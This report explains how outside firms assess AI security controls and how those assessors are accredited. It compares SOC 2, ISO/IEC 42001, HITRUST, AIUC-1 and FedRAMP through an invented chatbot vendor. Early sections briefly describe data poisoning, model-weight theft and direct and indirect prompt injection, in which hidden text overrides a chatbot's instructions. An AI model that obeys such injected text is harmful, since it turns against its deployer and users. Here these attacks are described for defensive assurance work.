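# How third-party assessors test AI security controls, and who accredits the assessors

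## What an independent assessment of AI security controls is

In an independent assessment of AI security controls, an outside firm examines the measures that protect an AI system. The firm compares those measures with a published set of requirements and issues a report or a certificate, which the company that builds or runs the system then shows to customers, insurers and governments. Many of these firms assessed other kinds of systems before they moved into AI. Coalfire's *Assessment* page, for example, advertises reviews of payment-card systems and of cloud services for US federal agencies alongside certification against ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI. People in the trade also refer constantly to SOC 2, a report that American accountants write on the controls of service companies, and HITRUST, a scheme that began in health care. The UK government's *Trusted third-party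 AI assurance roadmap* (2025) puts the number of companies in the British AI assurance market at more than 524, but that market also includes tests for bias and performance.

Most organisations buy their AI from someone else, as the British trade body techUK notes in *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*. These buyers seldom get the chance to test their suppliers directly. AI developers rarely let outsiders check their proprietary software, according to the Journal of Accountancy's *A new frontier*, and many buyers employ nobody who would know what to look for. If every buyer did test directly, a supplier with 200 customers would face 200 inspections of much the same records, and each inspection would reveal details of its defences to more people. One examination by a firm that all 200 customers trust costs less and reveals those details to fewer people.

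The reported strength of demand depends on the source. Welsh (2022), in *SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC 3 Reports*, called it commonplace for customers to request a SOC 2 report "as the cost of doing business", but Welsh worked for A-LIGN, a firm that sells such reports. CPA Canada's *Accountants play a critical role in building trust in AI* (2025) describes growing demand for the same kind of assurance over AI, which CPA Canada's own members would supply. techUK reports that investors now require assurance evidence before investing and that insurers consider it when deciding on cover.

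Hiring an assessor does not solve the problem of access either. Assessors told the UK government that they, too, struggle to get the information they need. Companies withhold it to protect commercial secrets, or because they fear that sharing too much will weaken their security.

### Controls, and what AI adds to ordinary security

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines a *security control* as a safeguard or countermeasure that protects the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information, meaning that outsiders cannot read it, nobody alters it without permission, and people can get it when they need it. NIST's glossary also has a broader entry, *security control and privacy control*, which includes policies, procedures and organisational structures as well as technical devices. The broader definition is more useful for AI because much of an AI system's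 protection depends on people doing regular tasks, such as reading an access list every quarter or signing off a release.

An AI system needs all the security controls that other software needs, from passwords to patches, but it also has parts that other software lacks. The European standard *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (ETSI, 2025) lists data poisoning and indirect prompt injection among the risks that set AI apart. To understand either risk, readers need to know what those parts are.

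The most valuable part of an AI system is usually the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that the model learns in training and that determine how it answers. The weights are stored in ordinary files, so anyone who copies those files can run the model without the restrictions its owner placed around it.

An attacker can act earlier by adding malicious examples to the training data, which is called data poisoning. The damage may show only much later, in the model's behaviour. An attacker can also infer sensitive facts about the training data from the model's answers, in an attack that ETSI calls model inversion.

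A prompt is the input that directs a model's response, and a system prompt is the standing instructions that the company supplies to guide the model's behaviour. Both are typically text, as is most of the other material a language model reads, and the model has no firm boundary between instructions to follow and material to work on. An attacker can exploit this by typing a message that overrides the company's instructions. In an indirect attack, the attacker hides instructions in a web page or an email for the model to read.

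Updates to an AI model are hard to approve because nobody can read a changed set of weights the way a programmer can read the changed lines of an ordinary program before it goes live. The approver has to rely on tests of how the new model behaves. Filters on input and output, which are part of what ETSI calls guardrails, add another layer of protection, but they let some attacks through and block some innocent customers.

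Standards bodies are still turning all this into requirements that an assessor can test. ETSI's standard sets out 13 principles, from secure design to the disposal of old models and data, and ETSI has published separate guidance on evaluating a system against them. In the United States, Pillitteri and Vassilev (2025), in *New NIST SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems Project*, observed that existing guidelines are often very high-level and called for actionable, measurable guidance. Their project adapts NIST's general catalogue of security controls to AI, including components such as training data, model weights and configuration settings. One of its five use cases is a company that adapts a language model to serve as an assistant. NIST renamed the project *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* in October 2026, after an executive order told federal agencies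 to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". In an annotated outline, *Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems* (2026), NIST planned to complete the series in 2027 if resources allowed.

Pellworth, an invented company, fits that use case and makes the rest easier to follow. It sells a customer-support chatbot to banks, shops and a few public agencies. To make it, Pellworth took a language model whose weights anyone can download and fine-tuned it, which means that it trained the model further on a smaller set of examples, in this case old support conversations. The fine-tuned weights are Pellworth's main asset, and they may carry traces of what real customers once wrote. The company has three controls:

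- **Control A** is a quarterly review of who can reach the model weights. A manager goes through the list and removes anyone who no longer needs access.
- **Control B** is approval of every model update before release. A named person must look at the test results and sign.
- **Control C** is a filter that reads each incoming message and blocks those written to hijack the chatbot.

Controls A and B depend on people and produce few records: four reviews a year and one signature per update. Control C is software that acts on every message, perhaps thousands of times a day, without anyone watching. An assessor needs quite different evidence for each.

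### The parties, who pays and who checks

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for this work, classifies assessments by the assessor's relation to what is being assessed. If Pellworth checks its own controls, that is a first-party activity. If a bank that uses the chatbot sends in its own testers, that is a second-party activity, because the bank has an interest as a user. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest. An outside consultant who carries out internal audits on Pellworth's behalf and under its control still counts as first-party.

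A third-party result typically involves four kinds of organisation. The table shows the usual payments, though individual schemes differ.

| Party | What it does | Who pays it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessed company (Pellworth) | Runs the controls and supplies the evidence | Its own customers | The assessor |
| Assessor | Tests the controls and issues the report or certificate | The assessed company | An accreditation body, the scheme owner or, for accountants, a licensing authority |
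| Scheme owner | Writes the criteria (the published requirements) and the rules for assessing against them | Often the companies and assessors that use the scheme | Depends on the scheme |
| Accreditation body | Judges whether an assessor is competent and impartial | As a rule, the assessors it examines | Governments or fellow accreditation bodies |

The table omits the bank that relies on the result because the bank usually neither makes nor receives these payments. It does not choose or instruct the assessor, and normally has no contract with it. The company being assessed hires the assessor, which gives the assessor a reason to keep that company happy. ISO/IEC's vocabulary defines independence as freedom from another organisation's control or authority, and impartiality as objectivity about the outcome, which can also be understood as freedom from conflicts of interest. An assessor that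 Pellworth pays but does not control can be independent by this definition and still have trouble being impartial.

Accreditation is the main way to check the assessors themselves. In Britain the national accreditation body is UKAS, which has run a programme to accredit firms that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001. It listed Schellman, an American assessor, and TÜV UK among the participants, with 12 more organisations in a second group of applicants. UKAS assesses the certifier, which in turn assesses companies such as Pellworth, so UKAS's name on a certificate does not mean that UKAS has examined the company's chatbot.

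These roles can overlap in practice. By ISO/IEC's definitions, a scheme owner can be a government authority or a trade association, and it can also be an assessor. An accreditation body can draw its authority from government, contracts, market acceptance or the scheme owners whose assessors it approves. A reader of a certificate therefore has to find out which organisation filled which role, because "accredited" may mean approved under government authority or under a private contract.

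### Kinds of assessment

Pellworth can choose among several exercises that involve the same interviews and requests for screenshots but produce documents that carry very different weight.

The cheapest kind of assessment is a self-assessment, in which Pellworth's own staff compare the three controls with the criteria and record the result. If the company then publishes a statement that it meets the criteria, ISO/IEC calls that statement a declaration. The declaration may well be true, but a customer who accepts it is taking Pellworth's word.

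A readiness assessment is a trial run for the full examination, often run by an outside firm. According to Welsh, it produces a list of the company's current controls and recommendations to carry out before the full examination, and it is meant for internal use. It does not support a certificate, and a readiness report is the wrong document for a supplier to offer as proof of security. Some firms sell both services. Coalfire, for example, sells audits as well as readiness assessments against ISO/IEC 42001.

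An attestation is a licensed accountant's written opinion on controls. The SOC 2 report is the usual example, and it is long. In the version that covers a period of time, according to *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), an appendix to Blanco and Best's written statement on cybersecurity issues affecting health benefit plans, the report has these parts:

1. a description of the system, which comes from the assessed company;
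2. a written assertion by the company's management that the description is fair and that the controls were suitably designed and worked;
3. the accountant's report, with an opinion on those same points, a description of the tests and their results.

Pellworth makes its assertions first, and the accountant then gives an opinion on them rather than a pass mark. Welsh points out that a company cannot technically fail a SOC 2 examination, but the accountant can issue a qualified opinion, which states reservations. The report is also somewhat confidential. It is meant for people who know enough about the system to interpret it, such as customers, business partners and regulators, not for the general public.

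Certification ends in a yes-or-no decision on whether an organisation has shown that it meets requirements fixed beforehand. The assessor gathers evidence against those requirements and reviews whether it is adequate, and then someone makes the decision. The organisation receives a certificate only if the decision is favourable. The certificate may be a single page, with the scope (what exactly the assessor covered) in a line or two of small print. Buyers tend to overlook ISO/IEC's caution that a statement of conformity does not in itself give any contractual or legal guarantee.

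ISO/IEC uses "attestation" for any statement that requirements have been met, including a certificate or a company's own declaration, but accountants use it only for their own opinions. This report uses the accountants' meaning, so a SOC 2 report is not a certificate, even if the supplier calls it one. Danielle Supkis Cheek of the audit-software company Caseware told the Journal of Accountancy that "assurance" is also a regulated term in many cases, so her company calls its document an "evaluation report".

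### Design, implementation and operation

In what NIST calls a *security control assessment*, the assessor tries to determine how far controls are "implemented correctly, operating as intended, and producing the desired outcome". A control can do well on one of these criteria and badly on another.

Design effectiveness concerns the control as described. Under *AS 2201*, a financial auditing standard from the PCAOB, the American regulator of company auditors, the auditor asks whether the control would meet its objective if people with the necessary authority and competence operated it as prescribed. *Deficiencies in Design, Implementation, or Operating Effectiveness*, from the US Congress's audit office, the GAO, gives an example from the office's own work. An agency whose method for estimating costs leaves out any analysis of uncertainty has a design deficiency, however carefully its staff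 follow the method. Pellworth's control A could have the same kind of flaw. Suppose the quarterly list shows every employee with access to the weights but omits the automated accounts that programs use to copy files. The manager could review every list correctly and still miss an automated account that an attacker had taken over.

To assess implementation, the GAO asks whether the control exists and whether the organisation has put it into operation. Pellworth could have an excellent written procedure for control B, with a named approver and a form to sign, and still fail this test if, on the day the assessor looks, the software that releases updates has no approval step and engineers push new models live on their own.

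To test operating effectiveness under the PCAOB's standard, an assessor checks whether the control is operating as designed and whether the person who performs it has the authority and competence to do so. The fuller kind of SOC 2 report covers how the control operated over a stated period, often a year. Suppose control C, the chatbot's filter, is well designed and running when the assessor visits in December, but an engineer switched it off for nine days in March because it slowed the chatbot down. A check in December alone would miss this, but a test that sampled days across the year might include one of the nine. The assessor would then record an exception, meaning a tested instance in which the control did not work as described.

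A harder case, which will often arise with AI systems, is a control that runs as specified but stops producing what NIST calls the desired outcome. Suppose Pellworth's filter ran on every message all year, exactly to specification, but in August attackers found a new wording that it did not recognise. By the PCAOB's definitions this is a failure of design, since the control no longer meets its objective even when it operates as prescribed, yet an assessor may have found the same design adequate in January. Unlike a list of people with access to a file, a filter against hijacking becomes less effective as attackers invent new methods, so an assessor who examines its design once a year is judging it against the attacks known at the time.

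## Checking that the assessor is accredited for the work

An auditor who has never worked with language models may well approve a filter like Pellworth's without asking when anyone last tried a new attack on it. A bank that receives Pellworth's certificate cannot interview the auditors, but it can check whether a competent outside body has examined the audit firm, and for what kind of work.

### The chain behind an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate

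For ISO/IEC 42001, checks start at the international level. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (Global ACI) began work on 1 January 2026. According to ANAB's *Global Accreditation Cooperation*, it unifies the work of two older organisations, the International Accreditation Forum (IAF) and its counterpart for laboratories, ILAC. Global ACI manages an arrangement under which accreditation bodies in different countries recognise each other's work after fellow accreditation bodies have evaluated them. UKAS describes this principle as "accredited once, accepted everywhere". Global ACI does not accredit certifiers itself.

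National or regional accreditation bodies come next. The main one for this work in the United States is the ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), the counterpart of UKAS in Britain. Certification bodies, or certifiers, are below them, followed by companies such as Pellworth.

If each approval in the chain is valid, a bank in London can accept a certificate from a certifier that ANAB accredited in America without asking UKAS to assess the certifier again. But each body assesses only those directly below it, so Global ACI does not assess Pellworth's certifier.

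### What a certifier has to show

Certifiers work under ISO/IEC 17021-1, a standard for firms that certify management systems of any kind. A management system is the policies, responsibilities and routines an organisation uses to run some part of its work, such as product quality or, under ISO/IEC 42001, AI. India's accreditation body, NABCB, sets out the requirements clause by clause in its *Artificial Intelligence Management System (AIMS) Documentation Review Report* (2026), a form for certifiers that want accreditation for AI management systems.

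The general standard lets the certifier decide what its people need to know, but requires it to write down those criteria for every job, from planning an audit to making the final decision. A competent evaluator must watch new auditors conduct an audit before the certifier lets them work, and the certifier must observe each auditor again from time to time. A new client gets an initial audit in two stages, a shorter surveillance audit in each of the next two years, and a full recertification audit in the third. The people who carried out the audit cannot decide whether to grant the certificate. The standard also has rules on impartiality.

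None of this is about AI. A separate standard, ISO/IEC 42006, fills that gap, and ISO (2025) published it in July 2025 as a supplement to the general one. As NABCB reproduces it, an auditor needs:

- education or professional training equivalent to university level;
- at least four years of full-time experience in IT or data protection, and a year or more of work on AI systems;
- 24 hours of training that covers audits of AI management systems;
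- at least ten days of auditing, or three management system audits, within the past five years.

Between them, the team's members must also understand machine learning, know every control in the annex to ISO/IEC 42001, and be able to trace signs of a serious incident back to the part of the management system where it arose. The certifier must match the team to the client's technical area. The certifier can define that area by the type of AI, such as image recognition or language processing, or by its use, such as fraud detection. A team that had worked only on image recognition would be a poor match for Pellworth's chatbot.

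These thresholds are modest enough that someone could meet the one-year requirement in a job that involved AI without ever having tried to hijack a chatbot or steal a model. A team leader should have taken part in three audits against ISO/IEC 42001, but for up to two years after the year of publication, until the end of 2027, three audits against ISO/IEC 27001 also count. Those audits cover information security management and need not involve any AI. The person who makes the final decision can have more general knowledge, provided that a different employee with the full qualifications reviews the audit report.

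ANAB accredited its first certifiers for AI work in 2024, before ISO/IEC 42006 was published in July 2025. ANAB's *ISO/IEC 42001* now lists ISO/IEC 42006 among the accreditation requirements. If a certifier was accredited before July 2025, a customer can reasonably ask when ANAB last assessed it and whether that assessment used the new rules.

### How an accreditation body checks a certifier

An accreditation assessment starts with documents. On NABCB's form, the certifier notes beside each clause where its own manuals cover the requirement. NABCB's assessors then mark each entry yes or no and add comments, and the form has room for two rounds of replies. Assessors usually also visit the certifier's office to read the files of finished audits and the training records of the auditors who did them.

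The accreditation body also sends people to watch real audits, because a firm can have its manuals and files in perfect order while its auditors ask poor questions. Schellman's application to ANAB took from the beginning of February to around the end of September 2024, according to Accounting Today's *Schellman takes the lead as an AI watchdog*. ANAB's people watched Schellman audit companies, starting with a contract-management firm called Evisort. UKAS also witnessed assessments in Britain, the United States, China and India during its pilot programme for ISO/IEC 42001.

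The certifier must then pass further checks to keep its accreditation. UKAS's policy *Implementation of IAF MD 17 Witnessing Activities*, which does not cover AI, spreads the witnessed audits for certifiers of quality, environmental and safety management over a five-year programme.

An invented example shows how much this supervision can catch. Suppose a certifier audits 150 companies against ISO/IEC 42001 in a year and does 15 of those audits badly. If the accreditation body watches two audits chosen at random, the chance that at least one of them is bad is 1 − (135/150 × 134/149), or about 19%. If its assessors also read the files of ten other audits, and bad work always shows in the file, the chance rises to about 73%. The accreditation body would therefore probably learn within a year or two that something was wrong at this certifier.

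Pellworth's customers get much less out of it, because the chance that the assessors look at Pellworth's own audit is only 12 in 150, or 8%. Even the 73% is too high, because auditors take more care when someone is watching them and a tidy file can conceal a careless interview. Accreditation establishes that the certifier has a competent process and that somebody supervises it. It doesn't establish that the two or three people who went to Pellworth did a good job, and in most cases nobody outside the certifier will ever check.

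An accreditation body can suspend or withdraw a certifier's accreditation. ANAB's register of withdrawals for management system certifiers has 78 entries from January 2020 to July 2026. ANAB classes 72 of them as voluntary, often because another firm had bought the certifier. Only one entry, for a firm called Graybie in April 2023, mentions a failure to meet requirements, and the reason given is partly financial. ISO/IEC 42001 does not appear in any entry. ANAB separately lists eight suspensions, six of them voluntary.

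Most certifiers may be doing their work properly. Accreditation bodies may also hesitate to use their strongest sanction, or a firm in difficulty may give up its accreditation before anyone can take it away, which the register would record as voluntary. Accreditation bodies do sometimes act against prominent organisations. According to a record of Ireland's parliament, the Oireachtas (2023), the Irish accreditation body INAB audited the National Standards Authority of Ireland in June 2023, found several failures to meet ISO/IEC 17021-1, and suspended some of the authority's certification functions on 11 July.

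### Accredited certifiers since 2024

Schellman (2024) announced on 24 September that it had become the first certifier with ANAB's accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001. A-LIGN (2024) followed a month later, and Sensiba, a Californian accounting firm, followed in May 2025. Young (2025) announced Coalfire's accreditation on 18 June 2025 in *Coalfire Earns ANAB Accreditation for ISO 42001, Advancing Global AI Governance Standards*.

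Britain was slower. BSI (2025) reported on 17 November that UKAS had accredited it, and UKAS confirmed that BSI was the first. LRQA, another large British certifier, has since obtained the same status. UKAS has closed its pilot and now handles applications routinely, according to its *Celebrating a new milestone in responsible AI assurance*.

More firms gained accreditation in 2026. ANAB accredited DQS, a German certifier. In July, Bureau Veritas announced in *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification* (2026) that the Italian body Accredia had accredited it, and O'Bannon (2026), in *Aprio Accredited to Certify Organizations On International AI Governance Standard*, reported that the American accounting firm Aprio had also qualified. In September, Lagonsin (2026), in *A Good Certification Group wins AI standard accreditation*, counted four certifiers accredited by JAS-ANZ, the joint body for Australia and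 New Zealand.

These announcements name ten different firms, so at least ten had gained accreditation by September 2026. The full number is probably a good deal higher, since UKAS alone had 19 firms in the two groups of its pilot. Adding up the national lists would overstate the total because some firms appear on several. BSI, for instance, is accredited by ANAB, UKAS and the Dutch body RvA (BSI, 2026).

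Firms that have applied for accreditation can be mistaken for accredited ones. ANAB publishes the names of its applicants, and its autumn 2026 list included four waiting for accreditation for ISO/IEC 42001, among them TÜV SÜD America and ControlCase. ControlCase had applied in March 2025. An applicant may later be accredited, but until then ANAB has not confirmed that it is competent for this work, even if it is already accredited for something else.

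### Other routes to standing

Other kinds of report have their own ways of approving assessors, and a customer has to look in a different place for each.

| Document | Who gives the assessor its standing | Where to check | Who can take it away |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certificate | An accreditation body such as ANAB or UKAS | The accreditation body's directory | The accreditation body |
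| SOC 2 report | A US state board of accountancy | The board's licence search and the profession's peer review file | The state board |
| HITRUST certification | HITRUST | HITRUST's list of external assessors | HITRUST |
| AIUC-1 certificate | AIUC | AIUC | AIUC |
| FedRAMP assessment | A2LA, an accreditation body, and then FedRAMP | The FedRAMP Marketplace | A2LA or FedRAMP |

Only a licensed firm of certified public accountants (CPAs) can issue a SOC 2 report. The licence covers accountancy in general, not AI specifically. The main check on quality is peer review, in which another CPA firm inspects a sample of the firm's work, normally every three years, under a programme run by the American Institute of CPAs (AICPA). If the firm examines the controls of service companies, the sample has to include at least one of those examinations. The firm can pass, pass with deficiencies or fail, and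 many firms' results are in a public file.

Peer review, like the witnessed audit, is better evidence about the firm than about any one report. If a firm issued 400 SOC 2 reports in the year under review and the reviewer opened four, the chance that Pellworth's was among them would be 1%. State boards revoke licences for reasons ranging from poor audits to tax offences, and the AICPA can expel a firm that refuses to cooperate with peer review. A customer who finds a valid licence but no recent peer review should ask the firm why.

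HITRUST authorises outside firms to carry out its assessments, but its own staff check each firm's work before deciding whether to issue a certificate. HITRUST therefore sees every assessment, whereas an accreditation body sees only a few. The same organisation also writes the criteria, approves the assessors and issues the result.

The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up, launched a standard called AIUC-1 in 2025 for AI agents, which are AI systems that can take actions such as sending emails or changing records. Zeltser points out in *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* that AIUC itself accredits the auditors, so their standing rests on AIUC's authority rather than an outside accreditation body's. AIUC does use some of the same methods as outside bodies. For example, Sensiba has provisional accreditation while a witness audit is under way. Sensiba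 names Schellman, Coalfire, BDO, Grant Thornton and Mastermind as the other auditors in the scheme. Several of these firms also certify against ISO/IEC 42001, so an "accredited" auditor may have ANAB's approval for one certificate and only AIUC's for another. The scheme is also too young to have much of a record of removing auditors who do poor work.

FedRAMP, the US government's programme for approving cloud services, has the strictest published rules. They would apply to Pellworth if it offered its chatbot to federal agencies as a cloud service. FedRAMP used to call its assessors third-party assessment organisations (3PAOs), and many firms still advertise under that name. FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules* replaces the term with "independent assessment service".

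Under FedRAMP (2026) rules in force since 4 July 2026, an assessor needs accreditation from the American Association for Laboratory Accreditation (A2LA). A2LA accredits assessors as inspection bodies under ISO/IEC 17020 because they examine a particular cloud service, not a company's management system. It carries out a surveillance assessment every year and a full reassessment at least every two years. If an assessor doesn't correct any failings within 75 days, the FedRAMP Marketplace marks it as "in Remediation", which customers can see.

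FedRAMP stops recognizing an assessor as soon as A2LA reports that the assessor's accreditation has lapsed. An assessor whose recognition is revoked twice can never regain it. FedRAMP also requires each assessor to complete at least two assessments every two years. When it consulted on that requirement, some firms objected that they had paid for A2LA accreditation only so that they could sell advice, according to FedRAMP's account of the comments.

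### Lookalike certificates and how to check a claim

Firms can generally issue certificates lawfully without accreditation, and respectable ones do, especially when a standard is new. LRQA certified Emirates Health Services to ISO/IEC 42001 in April 2024, according to FM Business Daily's *LRQA expands digital trust capabilities with ISO 42001 certification* (2025). That was five months before ANAB accredited anyone for this work and well over a year before UKAS did. A-LIGN also certified customers before it was accredited. These audits may have been good, but neither ANAB nor UKAS had yet confirmed that the firms were competent to do them.

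An accredited certifier can still issue unaccredited certificates. UKAS's *Certification Body accreditation* lists an April 2025 edition of the UKAS policy on this. Accredited and unaccredited certificates can be hard to tell apart. ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires a certificate to include details such as the client's name, the dates, the scope, a unique code and the certifier's own mark, and an unaccredited certifier can print all of these. The standard allows an accreditation symbol but does not require one, although an accreditation body may have stricter rules.

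Some certificates are forged. ANAB keeps a public list of cases, mostly under older standards. One forger used a certificate number that ANAB had given to another company. In another case, someone removed the expiry date from an expired certificate. An organisation in China set up a website under almost the same name as an accredited American certifier and displayed ANAB's symbol on it. In South Korea, a subcontractor issued certificates in the name of the Canadian certifier Certech without Certech's knowledge, and Certech eventually withdrew all its Korean certificates. ISO/IEC 42006 now forbids certifiers to outsource audits against ISO/IEC 42001, which should make abuse by subcontractors less likely.

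Suppose that Pellworth sends its bank a certificate from Tarnbrook Certification, another invented company. ANAB accredited Tarnbrook in 2021 for ISO/IEC 27001, and Tarnbrook has applied for ISO/IEC 42001 but does not have it yet. Its website truthfully describes it as "ANAB-accredited", and its certificate for Pellworth looks just like the ones it issues for information security. The bank can find the problem in a few minutes:

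1. Find the certifier in the accreditation body's own directory. The bank should go there directly and not follow a link from the certificate or the certifier's website, which may lead to a copy. ANAB's *Artificial Intelligence* page warns that ANAB has no connection with a body called AQAI, whose name could easily mislead a buyer. ANAB's *Management Systems Certification Bodies Directory* has separate lists for accredited firms, applicants, suspensions and withdrawals, so it matters which list the name is on.

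2. Match the legal entity. Large firms often certify through a subsidiary, and ANAB's lists contain names such as Schellman Compliance, LLC and Grant Thornton Certifications LLC. The full name on the certificate should be the same as the one in the directory. If Tarnbrook Certification Ltd issued the certificate but ANAB accredited Tarnbrook Certification LLC, the bank should ask how the two are related.

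3. Read the accredited scope. Tarnbrook fails here, because its entry covers ISO/IEC 27001 only. The wording needs some care, since accreditation can mention the right standard and still be for a different job. TRECCERT, for example, has ANAB's accreditation in connection with ISO/IEC 42001, but for certifying individual people as auditors and implementers, not for certifying companies.

4. Check the dates. The accreditation should have been in force when the certifier made its decision. An ordinary management system certificate also lasts no more than three years. One of the forgeries on ANAB's list claimed to be valid for five.

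5. Look for the accreditation mark on the certificate. If it is missing, the bank should ask the certifier whether it issued this particular certificate under its accreditation. Two designs of the international mark will be in circulation for some time, because ANAB expects the old IAF mark to remain in use until at least 1 January 2029. As the forgeries show, a mark means little unless the directory confirms it.

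6. Look up the certificate itself. IAF CertSearch is an international database in which customers can check a supplier's certificates and receive alerts when their status changes, as described by Johnston (2025), in *IAF Mandatory Document 28 Drives Upload of Over 2.5 Million Certifications*. All accredited management system certificates are supposed to be in it under a rule that took effect on 26 October 2024, according to Garner (2024), in *IAF Database (CertSearch)*. If Pellworth's is missing, the bank can ask Tarnbrook directly, since ISO/IEC 17021-1 obliges a certifier to give the status of any certificate on request.

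A certifier's certificates can stay visible in the database for three months after it loses its accreditation, according to IAF CertSearch's *Manage CB Accreditation*. The bank should therefore also look at the accreditation body's list of withdrawals, and repeat the check when Pellworth's certificate comes up for renewal.

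## Choosing the criteria, the type of assessment and the scope

Even if Pellworth's next certificate comes from an accredited certifier, the bank still has to find out what the certifier examined. Pellworth decides much of that before any auditor arrives, when it chooses the criteria, the type of assessment and the scope. Choosing the criteria is hard because no single framework covers the whole field. According to the Journal of Accountancy, the vendor first needs to consider its own AI risks and what it is trying to guard against.

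### What each set of criteria examines

The table compares six options, two of which this report has not yet described. The Cloud Security Alliance (CSA), an industry association, publishes the AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of controls, and runs STAR for AI, a programme in which companies publish how well they meet those controls. The AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) is NIST's general guide to managing AI risks.

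| Criteria | What the assessor examines | What a good result means | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | The company's management system for AI | The company has a working system for managing its AI | Three years, with yearly surveillance audits |
| SOC 2 | Controls that the company describes | In an accountant's opinion, the controls meet general criteria | No expiry date; the opinion covers a past date or period |
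| HITRUST ai1 or ai2 | Up to 44 AI security requirements | A deployed AI system meets them, and an underlying HITRUST certification covers ordinary security | One year for ai1, two for ai2 |
| AI Controls Matrix and STAR for AI | The company's controls, compared with a catalogue | Depends on whether the company or an outsider did the checking | Depends on the level |
| AIUC-1 | An AI agent's behaviour under attack, and the company's controls | The named agent passed the tests and the audit | 12 months, with new tests at least every three |
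| NIST AI RMF | Nothing, unless a company hires someone to compare its practices with the guide | NIST issues no certificate | Not applicable |

ISO/IEC 42001 covers how a company manages AI. Pellworth would have to set a policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks of its chatbot and the chatbot's effects on people, audit itself, and correct the problems it finds. An annex lists 38 controls, and the company states which apply and why it has left out the rest. None of the 38 specifically requires a quarterly review of access to model weights, so the audit covers control A only if Pellworth's own risk assessment led the company to adopt it. The auditors also do not have to try to hijack the chatbot.

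In a SOC 2 examination, the accountant judges the company's controls against the AICPA's Trust Services Criteria, which fall into five categories: security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. The criteria are broad goals, such as giving access only to people who need it, and the company decides how to meet them. Control A fits easily under access. Control B fits under change management, where the accounting firm Baker Tilly suggests that companies track all model updates and retraining. Pellworth could also list control C, although the current criteria do not specifically call for a defence against prompt injection.

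HITRUST's requirements are a much closer match. They include restricting access to AI models, controlling changes to them, and filtering inputs, which correspond to controls A, B and C. Another covers security evaluations such as red teaming, in which people attack the system to find its weaknesses. HITRUST wrote the requirements to address 13 threats, including data poisoning and model theft. It warns that the certification does not cover bias, privacy or the safety of the people the system affects, and that it is not exhaustive even on security.

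Only organisations that deploy an AI system can obtain ai1 or ai2. Pellworth qualifies, and would have qualified even without fine-tuning. HITRUST gives the example of a vendor whose software sends customer reviews to OpenAI's GPT-4o and returns a report. That vendor can apply, but a job board whose staff paste résumés into a chatbot cannot, because it has no AI system of its own. Pellworth's customers cannot obtain the certification for Pellworth's chatbot either. HITRUST also refuses to certify software that is built but not installed, so a developer that only publishes model weights for others to download would not qualify.

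AIUC-1 is the only one of the six built around repeated attacks on the AI system itself. Schellman describes thousands of adversarial scenarios drawn from real incidents, and the Cloud Security Alliance says the tests look for problems such as prompt injection, leaked data and unsafe use of tools. An auditor separately reviews the company's other controls once a year. AIUC-1 has more than 50 controls in six areas, ranging from security to effects on society. The attacks provide good evidence about control C but very little about control A, since a chatbot can resist every hostile message while a former employee still has access to its weights. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* cautions that documents alone can satisfy some of the controls on safety and society.

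The first version of the CSA's AI Controls Matrix, published in July 2025, had 243 control objectives. That makes it a useful checklist, but a company's entry in the CSA's public STAR Registry may contain only the company's own answers to a questionnaire. The CSA has also added AIUC-1 certificates to the registry, so a buyer who hears that a supplier is "in STAR" needs to open the entry to see what kind of evidence it contains.

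NIST's framework is also useful, mainly for organising a company's own work. It is not a certification scheme, so a supplier that claims to be "NIST AI RMF certified" has either misunderstood it or is trying to mislead customers.

### A date, a period or a cycle

SOC 2 reports come in two types. In a Type 1 report, the accountant gives an opinion on the company's description of its system and on the design of its controls as of a single date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls worked throughout a period. If Pellworth gets a Type 1 report as of 31 March and an engineer switches off the chatbot's filter on 1 April, the report is still correct, because it covers only 31 March.

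The length of a Type 2 period also affects how many instances of each control the accountant can test. If Pellworth updates its model every six weeks, a 12-month period would contain four access reviews under control A and eight or nine approvals under control B. A three-month period would contain only one access review and about two approvals, but the report would still be labelled "Type 2". Control C acts on every message, so even the shorter period would give the accountant thousands of instances to choose from.

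The ISO cycle instead begins with a two-stage audit. In stage 1, the auditors read the company's documents, review the proposed scope, and check whether the company has done an internal audit and is ready for stage 2. In stage 2, they interview staff and examine records to see whether the management system works in practice. Later surveillance audits each cover only part of the system. An auditor may well look at a year of Pellworth's records, but the certificate contains no list of tests and no opinion that a particular control worked all year.

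HITRUST sells its AI assessment only as an addition to one of its three general security assessments, called e1, i1 and r2, with r2 the most demanding. Pellworth can add ai1 to an e1 or i1 assessment, or ai2 to an r2. If Pellworth meets the AI requirements but fails the underlying assessment, HITRUST issues a "validated only" report and no AI certificate. If it fails only the AI part, it still gets the ordinary certificate, so a customer who wants assurance about AI needs to look for "ai1" or "ai2" by name.

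An ai2 certificate lasts two years, but HITRUST requires an interim assessment by the first anniversary, and this includes a sample of the AI requirements. HITRUST can revoke the ai2 certificate at that point and leave the r2 in place, but a company that loses its r2 certification also loses its ai2.

AIUC-1 has the shortest interval between tests. Fin, which sells an AI agent for customer service, says in *AIUC-1 Certification* that a company must repeat the technical tests at least every three months to keep its certificate valid. The certificate reflects only the annual audit, so a buyer has to ask for the latest test results separately.

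### How SOC 2 is changing for AI

A SOC 2 report relies on two sets of AICPA criteria. The accountant uses the Trust Services Criteria to judge the controls, and the description criteria to judge the company's description of its system. The AICPA proposed changes to both in the autumn of 2026, and neither proposal is final.

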